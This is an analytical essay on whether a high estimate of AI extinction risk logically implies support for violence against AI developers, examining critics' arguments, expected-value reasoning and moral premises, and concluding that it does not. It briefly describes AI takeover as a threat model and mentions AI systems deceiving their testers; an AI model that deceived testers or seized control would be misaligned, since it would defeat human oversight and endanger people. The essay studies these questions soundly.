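# Does a high estimate of AI extinction risk imply support for violence?

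## The claim, who makes it, and the terms it uses

For more than a decade, some computer scientists and technology executives have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A movement has formed around this warning, and its members lobby for regulation, propose treaties and do technical research on AI safety. Almost all of them condemn violence. Many onlookers find this hard to reconcile with the warning, and usually object that anyone who really thought AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies.

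The argument behind the taunt is that a person who believes AI will probably cause extinction should therefore support violence against the people developing it. The disputed part is the step from the belief to supporting violence (*the inference*, for short), which people use for quite different purposes.

Opponents of the AI safety movement mostly use the inference from extinction risk to violence to discredit the belief that the risk is high, and they generally do not want violence either. A campaigner looks like a potential terrorist for accepting the inference or a fraud for rejecting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a trap in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) and reprints social media posts that use it. "Have the courage of your convictions," wrote Trey Goff. Another poster wrote of people who hold these beliefs and stay peaceful that "they are weak, they believe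 in nothing". A third, João Camargo, wrote that expecting AI leaders to bring about extinction while ruling out force to stop them "is not coherent".

Some opponents go further and argue that because people who warn of AI extinction don't use violence, the warning is false. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, makes this argument in its title, which begins "If you really believed X, you would do violence about it" and ends "Therefore, not X." But a refusal to use violence could show at most that the speaker does not believe X, not that X is false.

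Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, makes a similar-sounding but different kind of claim. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), he calls violence the "predictable endpoint" of the ideology. This is a prediction about how warnings affect the people who hear them. It could be true or false whether or not the inference is sound, because people often act on bad arguments and don't always act on good ones.

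Some sympathizers also make the inference, and it troubles them. *taking political violence seriously* (2026), another LessWrong post, recounts a conversation with a friend who insisted that superintelligent AI must be impossible to build. The friend felt that if it were possible, the right response would be to want to kill everyone working on it, and that thought was so unbearable that the friend concluded the technology could not be possible. The post complains that safety advocates write their replies for trolls and leave people like this friend without an answer. The complaint is fair, because someone who accepts the inference and fears where it leads needs to hear what is wrong with it, and a flat condemnation of violence does not explain that.

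### A short history

The claim in its present form dates from 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, published an article in TIME that called on governments to halt AI development, by force if necessary. Zvi recalls that many critics then accused Yudkowsky of threatening violence, reasoning that anyone who expected everybody to die would of course threaten or use it.

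In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined in with the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which sorted those who warn about AI into "Baptists", the true believers, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. Andreessen called the Baptists' position "a conspiracy theory about math and code" that "is already calling for physical violence", and considered this extreme enough to justify questioning their motives. The essay accused the believers of having already concluded that violence was justified, but did not say that their belief *implies* violence.

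Someone posted a milder and more careful version of the claim as a question on LessWrong the same year. The questioner granted that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him do not advocate violence, but added that "it does seem like violence is the logical conclusion of their worldview", and asked why the subject was taboo. The questioner used "violence" loosely, to cover "more general efforts to disrupt AI progress", including coordinated cyberattacks. Some commenters defended the taboo on the grounds that people are bad at judging when to make exceptions to it. One compared the case to that of ethical vegans, who think farming is a moral horror and face the same insinuation that their view leads to violence, in their case against farmers. Another commenter agreed with the questioner that saying nothing about violence when the stakes are this high "seems inconsistent with their worldview".

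One respondent had often heard people say that *somebody else's* beliefs implied a case for violence, but had never heard anyone make that case sincerely. This was a reasonable summary in 2023. A few people have since acted or threatened to act, but in most of the published record, people still attribute the inference to others rather than draw it themselves.

The largest burst of such statements came in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the posts Zvi reprints date from those days and come from a thread Yudkowsky started to document the tactic. People with a grievance picked these posts, so they don't show how common the view is. The forum post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* says its writer had met the argument "a few times" in connection with AI and suspected that even this was an overestimate.

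By then, some people were also making the argument out of puzzlement about consistency rather than hostility or fear. One poster, writing as Ra, preferred looking dangerous to looking like "a feckless and insincere grifter". Another reasoned that Yudkowsky already supported enforcement by governments, so "your views justify violence of any kind". Whether that follows depends partly on what "violence" covers.

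### Private violence and lawful force

*Private violence* is force against people or property by anyone who acts without legal authority. *Lawful force* is force that a state uses or threatens to use to enforce a law or treaty that people know about in advance. If a country passed a licensing law for large AI systems and the police shut down a company that ignored it, the shutdown would be lawful force. A citizen who attacked the same company for the same reason would be committing private violence.

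Safety advocates who condemn violence almost always mean private violence. Zvi opens with "No exceptions" but then praises the movement for opposing all violence "other than that required by the state's enforcement of the law". Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) makes the same distinction, and *taking political violence seriously* points to Yudkowsky's admission there that violence is sometimes necessary because the law itself rests on it. Absolute statements like "political violence is never acceptable" are therefore a little misleading when quoted alone, because taken literally they would also forbid the police from using force.

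Private violence, as defined here, includes destructive sabotage, even when nobody gets hurt. Activists disagree about whether such sabotage is violence, and legal and dictionary definitions also differ. There is a serious case for a narrower definition. Hurting a person is morally very different from breaking a machine, and using "violence" for both makes them harder to distinguish, because English has no other convenient term for force against people.

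On the other side, many people already use the word "violence" broadly, and a movement that the public sees as violent will not repair its reputation by arguing about definitions. Attacks on property also tend to become attacks on people. The law commonly allows owners to defend their property with proportionate force, so a saboteur risks a physical confrontation, and setting fire to a building endangers anyone who may be inside. Stop AI, a protest group, counts property damage as violence in its nonviolence policy. PauseAI, a larger campaign to halt AI development, rejects all illegal activity, so it has less need to decide whether property damage is violence.

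The broad definition also fits the claim better. Critics who ask why nobody is bombing AI companies are asking about attacks on buildings at least as much as attacks on people, so a campaigner who defined violence to exclude sabotage would leave half of the question unanswered. The definition still has limits. Graffiti is vandalism, but few people would call it violence, because that word suggests force. Lawsuits, harsh criticism and lobbying for regulation fall well outside the definition, as one of the 2023 replies on LessWrong states explicitly.

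### How high is a high estimate?

People in the field call their estimate of the danger *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. This report uses p(doom) to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The AI in question is usually *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody has a good way to measure superintelligence directly, but the definition is clear enough for the argument.

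In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry made an unusual number of public estimates of extinction risk. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, a previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Franzen (2026) reports this from a sceptic's point of view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). In October Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put the risk at one in three within ten years and added, "It depends on what we do next." EconoTimes'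 *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) took his remarks from a recording of the event.

Some researchers give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no time limit. It lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and the companies do not slow down together. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner reports both views and also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, who gave 10% to 20% in an August 2026 interview. Hinton said in the same interview that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

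Some of the gravest warnings are about losing control of AI rather than about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control is also called an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over the world that people cannot win back. Everyone might die as a result, or most people might live on with no say in their future. Someone can consistently put the probability of takeover at 40% and of extinction at 10%, so a critic who takes "loss of control" to mean that we will all be dead soon is responding to a different claim.

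Surveys tend to blur the same distinction. The largest one to ask researchers for probabilities, which collected its answers in 2023, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). One question, answered by 1,321 researchers, asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the answers to that question to compare them with those of AI models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. People who work on existential risk for a living give higher estimates. In a February 2026 poll, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from that community gave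 a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Newer surveys cover questions other than the probability of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a view about policy. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about mass death. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction would involve far more deaths, so the panel's estimate for it would presumably be lower.

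The usual "high" estimate among insiders is between one in ten and one in three, and few insiders think extinction is more likely than not. Read literally, a claim about people who think that AI will *probably* kill everyone therefore applies to a small group. But critics can make their argument without "probably". A 10% chance of losing more than eight billion people is an expected loss of more than 800 million lives, which is enough to start the argument for anyone who reasons from expected losses.

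The inference also covers many people besides activists. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 signed a public statement on the risk of extinction with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (2026) recounts. In a poll of roughly 2,300 people that Franzen cites, dated September 9, 2026, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The polling firm leans Democratic and has been criticized for leading questions, and "eventually threaten" is much weaker than "kill". Even if the poll greatly overstates concern, the inference would have to hold for millions of people who have never thought of attacking anyone, and for the executives who run the AI companies.

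## The argument premise by premise

The friend who decided that superintelligence must be impossible to build was reacting to an argument. The person who recounted their conversation on LessWrong set it out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. If someone builds it, the result will almost certainly be terrible for humanity.
3. If something will be terrible for humanity, people should do everything they can to stop it.
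4. Political violence stops things, because it makes the public take a problem more seriously and frightens the people who are causing it.
5. So people who believe that superintelligence is coming should turn to violence.

Several of these steps don't work as worded. The first has to mean that someone will build superintelligence *unless people intervene*, because if it were inevitable, nothing could stop it. Nobody can literally do "everything they can", because some ways of opposing a technology rule out others. For example, a person in prison for an attack can't spend the year persuading legislators.

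The conclusion is also too broad, because it is about people who believe that superintelligence is coming, and that belief covers only the first of the four steps before it. Someone can believe that superintelligence is coming and will be terrible but think that violence would not stop it, and the argument gives that person no reason to be violent. A critic who says that a campaigner's beliefs lead to violence therefore has to show that the campaigner holds all of the beliefs in the argument, including that violence would stop superintelligence.

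### Filling in what is missing

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments that critics make in the press and rewrote each one with numbered premises to see which premises mattered most. They did not cover the argument about violence, but the same method helps with it.

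The friend's third step is a crude form of the *bridge principle*, the moral premise that a large enough danger requires or permits any means of stopping it. The name comes from its job, which is to connect a claim about facts to a claim about what people should do. Without limits it is hard to accept. It would approve of flooding a house to put out a kitchen fire when there is an extinguisher on the wall, and of killing an innocent bystander if that somehow helped too. Most people would add that there must be no better means, and that the act must not break a moral rule that still applies. Each of these limits then needs a premise of its own, which gives this argument:

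1. Unless people intervene, AI will probably cause human extinction (the risk estimate).
2. Private violence against AI developers would lower the probability of extinction (the efficacy premise).
3. No better means of lowering it is available.
4. No side constraint forbids the violence. A side constraint is a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, that forbids an act even when the act would produce a better outcome.
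5. When extinction is probable, people should support any means of making it less likely, provided that no better means is available and no side constraint forbids it (the bridge principle, with its limits).
6. So people should support private violence against AI developers.

This version is valid. Anyone who accepts the five premises and rejects the conclusion is contradicting themselves.

The risk estimate is only one of the argument's five premises. Three people could all put p(doom) at 90% and still reject the conclusion for different reasons. One might think that attacks would make extinction more likely, another that a treaty campaign has better prospects, and the third that murder is wrong even when it would help.

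A higher estimate can affect the other premises indirectly. Someone who thinks that moral rules can be broken when the stakes are high enough will find it easier to set such a rule aside if they put the risk at 90% rather than 1%. Someone who also expects extinction soon may think that treaties will take too long. But a critic who relies on these further arguments has to make them.

For people with lower estimates, the bridge principle has to be stronger. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% doesn't think extinction is probable, so the principle would have to require drastic action even at 10%. It would then apply to other dangers too. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe required people to attack AI developers, it would also require them to attack anyone whose work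 carried a similar risk of nuclear war. Few of the people who taunt AI safety campaigners would accept that conclusion.

It also matters whether the bridge principle *requires* violence or only *permits* it. João Camargo, in one of the posts that Zvi reprints, claimed only permission when he wrote that assassinations would be "clearly justified". Trey Goff assumes an obligation when he demands that people have the courage of their convictions. The taunt works only if violence is required, since people can consistently decline to do something that is merely allowed.

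### Four meanings of "imply"

People who argue about whether a high p(doom) implies violence often mean different things by "imply". In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate from April 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira put the inference to John Alioto, an AI engineer who considers Shapira's own p(doom) of around 50% unjustified. Shapira mentioned the writer Sarah Haider, who had argued in good faith that someone with a high p(doom) would naturally call for violence, or at least condone it. Alioto called this "an absolutely valid argument".

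Shapira and Alioto had mostly been discussing airstrikes to enforce a treaty until Shapira explained that the question was about attacks like the one on Altman's home. "I categorically reject it," Alioto replied, arguing that people are not responsible for what others with the same beliefs do. Shapira pointed out that the question was whether it would be rational to condone the attack, not who was to blame for it. Alioto said it would not be rational either. Part of the confusion came from the word "violence", but "imply" also has at least four meanings here, and the answer depends on which one people have in mind.

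In the strictest sense, one claim implies another if accepting the first and denying the second would be a contradiction. A high p(doom) does not imply support for violence in this sense, because it is an estimate of what will happen and support for violence is a view about what people should do. David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how they got there. Philosophers now use *Hume's law* to mean the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a moral conclusion.

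Hume's law is controversial because it has apparent counterexamples. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior started from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or people ought to shoot every New Zealander, since logic lets anyone add "or" and any other claim to a true statement. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, proved a version of the law that such cases don't refute. Her proof holds every fact fixed and changes only the moral standard, meaning which possible states of the world count as ideal. Descriptive statements stay true through any such change, but moral statements can become false. If a change of standard can make the conclusion false while the premises stay true, the conclusion does not follow from them.

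Russell's version allows an exception when the premises guarantee that the conclusion stays true under every standard. Prior's sentence falls under this exception because the half about tea keeps it true regardless of the half about New Zealanders.

The inference about AI doesn't qualify for the exception. Suppose p(doom) is 90% and every other fact about AI stays the same. Violence might be a duty if a better outcome excuses anything, but it is forbidden if killing is always wrong. The facts are consistent with both moral standards, so they can't entail either verdict.

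Another of Russell's examples is more useful to people who reject the inference. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If they are right, a non-moral fact can rule out a duty. So if nobody can prevent extinction by private violence, nobody has a duty to prevent it that way.

Hume's law is still a weak defence. "The building is on fire" does not logically entail "You should leave" either, but it is good advice. The law does establish that critics need an argument for the bridge principle and can't just accuse their opponents of being illogical. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book of the same name, Pigden (2025) explains that a rule connecting facts of some kind to a moral conclusion won't be a truth of logic even if it is true.

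Alioto also made a different mistake about logic. When asked what would be reasonable if p(doom) were high, Alioto answered that "from false comes anything", so people who start from a false assumption can reach any conclusion. In standard logic, a contradiction entails everything, but an ordinary false belief entails some things and not others. Someone who thinks that AI is harmless can still work out what would follow if it were not. Otherwise, only people with a high p(doom) could discuss the inference. Shapira made much the same reply, that a picture of the world has consequences whether or not it is accurate.

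Most people who use the inference probably mean "imply" more loosely. A fire implies that you should leave because everyone agrees, without saying so, that people should avoid burning to death. Haider's version, about the natural thing to do, seems to rely on shared moral views in the same way. Ordinary morality includes a duty to help prevent disasters, but also a strong rule against killing and an expectation that citizens leave force to the state. People disagree about whether those rules give way when everyone's life is at stake, so a critic can't take the answer for granted. Shared moral views also can't establish that violence would work or that nothing else would, because those are questions of fact.

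"Imply" can also mean "make more likely", as when wet streets imply rain. In this sense a high estimate gives the conclusion some support, because this case for violence depends on AI being dangerous. But the same estimate supports treaties, safety research and voluntary slowdowns at least as much.

A high estimate is close to useless as evidence about what a particular person will do. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same statement. People can agree with it and still think the risk is low, but the concern is clearly common.

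Some people who believe AI threatens civilization are building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". It adds that Musk has indicated he is competing anyway because others would build superintelligence regardless. So the same belief can lead one person to campaign for a ban and another to start an AI company.

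Even if people with a high estimate of AI extinction risk were more likely to commit violence, almost all of them could still be nonviolent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million people who hold this belief would attack an AI company, compared with one in ten million people who don't. Believers would be ten times as likely to attack, but 999,999 in a million never would.

The remaining meaning is the psychological one, that the belief *causes* some people to become violent. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* warns that fear of the end times can push people into acts they would otherwise avoid. Its example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified a bombing campaign of nearly 20 years as a way to avert the disaster he believed modern technology would bring. Garry Tan's prediction that the ideology ends in violence is also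 a causal claim, and it could be true even if the argument is bad.

### Three directions

People also run the argument in three directions:

- Forward: you believe that AI will probably cause extinction, so you should support violence.
- Backward against the speaker: you don't support violence, so you don't really believe it.
- Backward against the belief: believing it leads to violence, so it is false.

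The forward direction is the numbered argument above, which is only as good as its premises. The *sincerity test* turns that argument against the speaker, which requires an extra step from "should" to "would". Many people believe they should exercise and don't, so even a duty to be violent would not show that a peaceful person was lying. The test also raises separate questions about how belief shows up in behaviour.

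The argument against the belief is the strangest of the three, because it draws a conclusion about what a future technology will do from how people might react to the prospect.

### Can a belief be false because of where it leads?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers that this is an *appeal to consequences*, the fallacy of judging whether a claim is true by whether its consequences are welcome. If the reasoning worked, the essay argues, people could conclude without studying computers that either nothing can be smarter than a human brain or anything smarter must be easy to control. The laws of physics would also have to rule out any fact that someone could use to argue for violence.

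The same method would also refute beliefs that its users hold. Zvi describes accelerationists (people who want AI to advance faster) who have threatened violence against AI's opponents, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a belief were false whenever it led to threats, the belief that AI will cure diseases would be false too. The same problem arises outside AI. *You can't trust violence* mentions that people have bombed abortion clinics and justified it as preventing the murder of unborn children. Those bombings are not evidence about whether a fetus has the moral status of a child.

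People do reason this way, even though the argument looks too weak to believe when written out. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Campbell and Kay tested the idea that people deny a problem when they dislike its usual solution. Three of their four studies concerned the environment, and these suggested that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science comes partly from a conflict between their values and the solutions people usually discuss. In the fourth study, which was about crime, disliking a solution made people with more liberal views, who favoured gun control, sceptical of the problem.

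Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports Campbell as saying that, logically, a proposed solution should not affect belief in the problem, but that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". The studies dealt with policies such as regulation, not with violence, so applying them to the friend who could not bear to believe in superintelligence is a guess, though a plausible one because the friend thought violence was the only cure. If the guess is right, more evidence about AI probably would not have helped much, and the friend needed a reason to doubt the other premises.

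Some people who seem to be making the argument against the belief are really objecting to people promoting it. After the attack on Altman's home, Shoshana Weissmann wrote that "those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that it had to stop. Zvi objects that the post offers no argument about whether the idea is true. But Weissmann may not have meant to offer one, since the post is about what people should say. It isn't a fallacy to consider consequences when deciding whether to say something. A person can believe a warning is accurate and still think its phrasing does more harm than good.

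Arguments that blame extinction warnings for some harm need evidence that the warnings caused it, which critics often leave out. Swoboda and colleagues examined one such argument, that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harms AI already does. One premise was that this talk increases hype and investment. They found no evidence for that and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Anyone who blames warnings for violence also has to rule out other explanations. Even if warnings did cause violence, that would not change how dangerous AI is.

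Cole Wyeth, writing on LessWrong, reads the argument more charitably. Wyeth finds it infuriating because it turns a conversation about AI into one about Wyeth's honesty, but thinks it also expresses "a heuristic that seems valid", namely that ideas which incite people to drastic acts are dangerous. Wyeth compares this heuristic to an immune system that protects people from an idea before they have absorbed it. In the case of AI, Wyeth thinks the idea being rejected is harmless. People reject it on sight because it resembles ideas that make people violent, although most people who accept the whole set of ideas do nothing drastic.

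The rule makes sense for someone who can't check an argument properly and would do irreversible harm by acting on a bad one. Clever people can build convincing cases for terrible things, and a listener who can't find the flaw doesn't have to go along. The blogger Vivek Haldar applies the rule with some restraint in *AI doomers will doom us*. Haldar thinks the hosts of the podcast should have waited a while before supporting Yudkowsky when he defended airstrikes on datacenters even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Someone can follow this advice without deciding that the argument is wrong.

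The rule is much less useful when people can check the claim for themselves. In the debate with Shapira, Alioto said that Kaczynski's violence had invalidated anything he could have said on any subject, forever. Shapira asked about a mathematical theorem. Alioto agreed that mathematics was different because anyone can verify it, and limited his point to opinions. Forecasts about AI fall between mathematics and opinion. Nobody can verify them like a proof, but people can test parts of the case for them, such as claims about how AI systems behave when they have a chance to deceive their testers. Where such evidence exists, it is a better guide to whether a forecast is right than who else believes it.

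A terrible conclusion shows at most that something is wrong with the argument for it, which may be only weak evidence against the risk estimate. Suppose someone gives the risk estimate a 50% chance of being right and the other four premises a 5% chance of all being right, and treats the two as independent. This person then becomes certain that the conclusion is false, without knowing which premise is false. Because the argument is valid, the premises can't all be true, which rules out a combination that had a 2.5% chance. The risk estimate is left with 47.5 of the remaining 97.5 percentage points, so confidence in it falls only from 50% to about 49%.

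If the same person had given the other four premises a 95% chance, their confidence in the risk estimate would have dropped to about 5%. So the terrible conclusion gives people a strong reason to doubt the danger only if they were already almost sure that violence would work, that nothing else would work better and that morality allowed it. Hardly anyone who uses this argument to dispute the danger believes all three.

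Many people also reject violence for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever the future holds will reject the premise that would permit it, but that gives them no reason to change their estimate of p(doom).

Safety advocates sometimes respond to this wariness too quickly. *You can't trust violence* says that AI poses unacceptable risks and that this "is simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A commenter objected that "unacceptable" is a judgment, and that people with dangerous ideologies also call their core beliefs facts. The commenter did not consider campaigners for a pause in AI development dangerous at present, but thought they were defending themselves badly. The criticism is right, because a true belief can still make people dangerous when combined with a false one about what violence would achieve.

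## Why the size of the danger does not settle what would reduce it

People who make the inference often go straight from a high p(doom) to the efficacy premise, that violence would reduce the risk. In the 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that if doom is certain or incredibly likely, "then any actions that prevent it or slow it down are worth pursuing", and called this a matter of expected value. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. That is a sensible way to approach the question, but the argument applies only to actions that prevent or slow doom, and people disagree about whether an attack on an AI company would do either.

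### Working out the expected value

D is extinction, A is a violent act against AI developers, and B is the best lawful alternative, such as campaigning for a treaty. P(D|A) is the probability of extinction if someone commits the violent act, and P(D|B) is the probability if the same person takes the lawful course instead. V is the value that extinction would destroy, and c is the harm the violent act does directly, above all to its victims.

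The violent act has an expected loss of P(D|A)·V + c. The lawful course has an expected loss of P(D|B)·V, if its own costs are small enough to ignore. The expected advantage of violence over lawful action is the difference between the two:

[P(D|B) − P(D|A)]·V − c

If the result is positive, violence has the better expected outcome. If it is negative, lawful action does.

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 90% with lawful action and 91% after an attack. The attack then raises the risk by one percentage point. If the lives at stake are the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, before counting the attack's victims. If they also include future generations and total 10^16 (ten thousand trillion), the expected loss is 100 trillion lives. This person thinks extinction is very likely and has an overwhelming reason to oppose the attack, and that reason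 gets stronger as the number of lives at stake rises.

Now suppose someone else puts the risk at 2% with lawful action and 1% after an attack. Few people would call this person a doomer, yet on these numbers the formula favours violence unless the attack itself kills at least 80 million people. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on the gap between the two probabilities. You can't tell from a person's p(doom) how big that gap is or which probability is higher.

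P(D|A) has to reflect what the attack would cause. News of attacks on AI companies might be a sign that AI had become more dangerous, but that wouldn't mean the attacks had made it more dangerous.

Violence also has to be compared with the best lawful alternative. Critics often compare it with doing nothing, which makes it look better than it should. Suppose the risk is 93% if a worried person does nothing, 92% after an attack and 90% if that person works for a treaty. The attack lowers the risk by one percentage point compared with doing nothing, but leaves it two points higher than the treaty work would. Combining an attack with a campaign for the treaty has a better expected outcome than the campaign alone only if the attack helps the campaign more than it hurts it.

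The critics are right that the higher someone's estimate of extinction risk, the more an attack could in principle reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can hope to remove one percentage point at most, while someone who puts it at 90% could in principle remove ninety.

They are also right that a huge V outweighs c whenever the difference is positive. If an attack killed 1,000 people and V were eight billion lives, cutting the risk by one in eight million would save as many lives in expectation as the attack took. Many people find that repugnant and conclude that some moral rules hold regardless of the calculation. But anyone who opposes violence only because of its expected results can't rely much on the harm to its victims, and needs reasons to think the difference is zero or negative.

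### Puppies and cancer

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to argue that high stakes don't make an act effective. He asks how certain a parent has to be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. He considers 10%, 50% and 99.9%, and answers that the number doesn't matter because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He is responding to a feeling that an act so terrible must at least be effective.

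The LessWrong post about the friend who could not bear to believe in superintelligence calls the puppy analogy a poor one, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while AI researchers do build AI, which makes it much more reasonable to think that attacking them would slow AI down. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that the attacker would not recognize their own reasoning in the analogy. The commenter suggested a closer comparison, to someone who kills cigarette smokers so that their daughter's cancer won't come back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers would bring this person no closer to a cure.

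The objection is fair. Killing puppies doesn't change the child's chances, so the difference in the formula is zero and only the harm is left. An attack on developers would have some effect on AI progress, so the difference probably isn't exactly zero, but the attack could either raise or lower the risk of extinction.

A drastic treatment can fail to help even when the disease is deadly. In the 1990s, doctors gave thousands of women with advanced breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants. The women were dying, and the drugs did kill cancer cells. But in randomized trials, women who had this treatment lived no longer than those who had ordinary chemotherapy.

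### Tiny chances of success

A critic can accept that an attack would almost certainly fail and still argue that, if the stakes are astronomical, even a tiny chance of success is enough to justify it.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes a calculation by Bostrom that puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe above 10^16 human lives. On that figure, cutting the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. If so, a desperate act with a remote chance of working could seem worthwhile.

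Thorstad argues that people have inflated such values. One reason to be careful with them is that if humanity survived AI, a war or a pandemic could still wipe it out a century later, so preventing one extinction does not secure all of those future lives. But the objection remains even if V is smaller. If V counts only the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 8,000 lives.

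A better reply is that a violent act also has a tiny chance of making things worse. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected net loss is 8,000 lives, plus the harm to the attack's victims. If the stakes were a million times larger, the expected net loss would be a million times larger too.

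An attack could backfire. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggests that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to deploy their systems rather than pause, and that companies would cite security as a reason to classify research and cancel outside audits. Judging how likely this is requires evidence about how people respond to violence, but nobody can estimate such effects to the nearest millionth. So nobody can know that a one-in-a-million chance of success is larger than the chance of doing harm.

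Blaise Pascal's wager has the same problem. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A standard reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds, and anyone who counts one remote possibility has to count the others too.

The chances of helping and of backfiring don't have to cancel out, however. Someone might have a reason to think that an attack was more likely to help than to backfire, and a large V would then make even a small advantage matter a great deal. But the argument would depend on that reason, and the critic would have to give it, because astronomical stakes don't show that an attack is more likely to help.

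Large stakes also make lawful long shots more valuable. If a one-in-a-million chance of stopping extinction by force is worth thousands of lives, so is a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it by persuading a legislator, which doesn't require killing anyone. Someone who gives up a three-in-a-million chance of helping through lawful work for a one-in-a-million chance through violence has made a bad choice, however much is at stake.

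Some philosophers object to the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justifies desperate acts. They use *fanaticism* for the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that people should ignore probabilities below some very small level, and a few philosophers still defend versions of this idea. People who accept it can still worry about AI, because a 10% chance of extinction isn't tiny, but they have to give up that argument for desperate acts.

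### When extinction seems almost certain

A high estimate of extinction risk leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that an attack would bring any. If someone gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, an attack could lower that chance by at most one percentage point and could in principle raise it by 99, so people with such estimates may seem to have nothing to lose. But a patient with a 1% chance of survival could also in principle gain 99 points from any medicine, and that doesn't make a randomly chosen one likely to work.

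The argument for violence fails if the estimate is exactly 100%, because an attack cannot prevent an extinction that is certain whatever anyone does, and can only harm people. The critic in the 2023 discussion who said that a p(doom) of 1 justifies "any action with a non-zero probability of success" was therefore describing actions that cannot exist.

The critic may have meant that extinction is certain *unless somebody does something drastic*. This is coherent, but it means that no law, treaty or discovery could save anyone while violence might, and that claim would need a lot of defending. Hardly anyone believes it, and even Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival.

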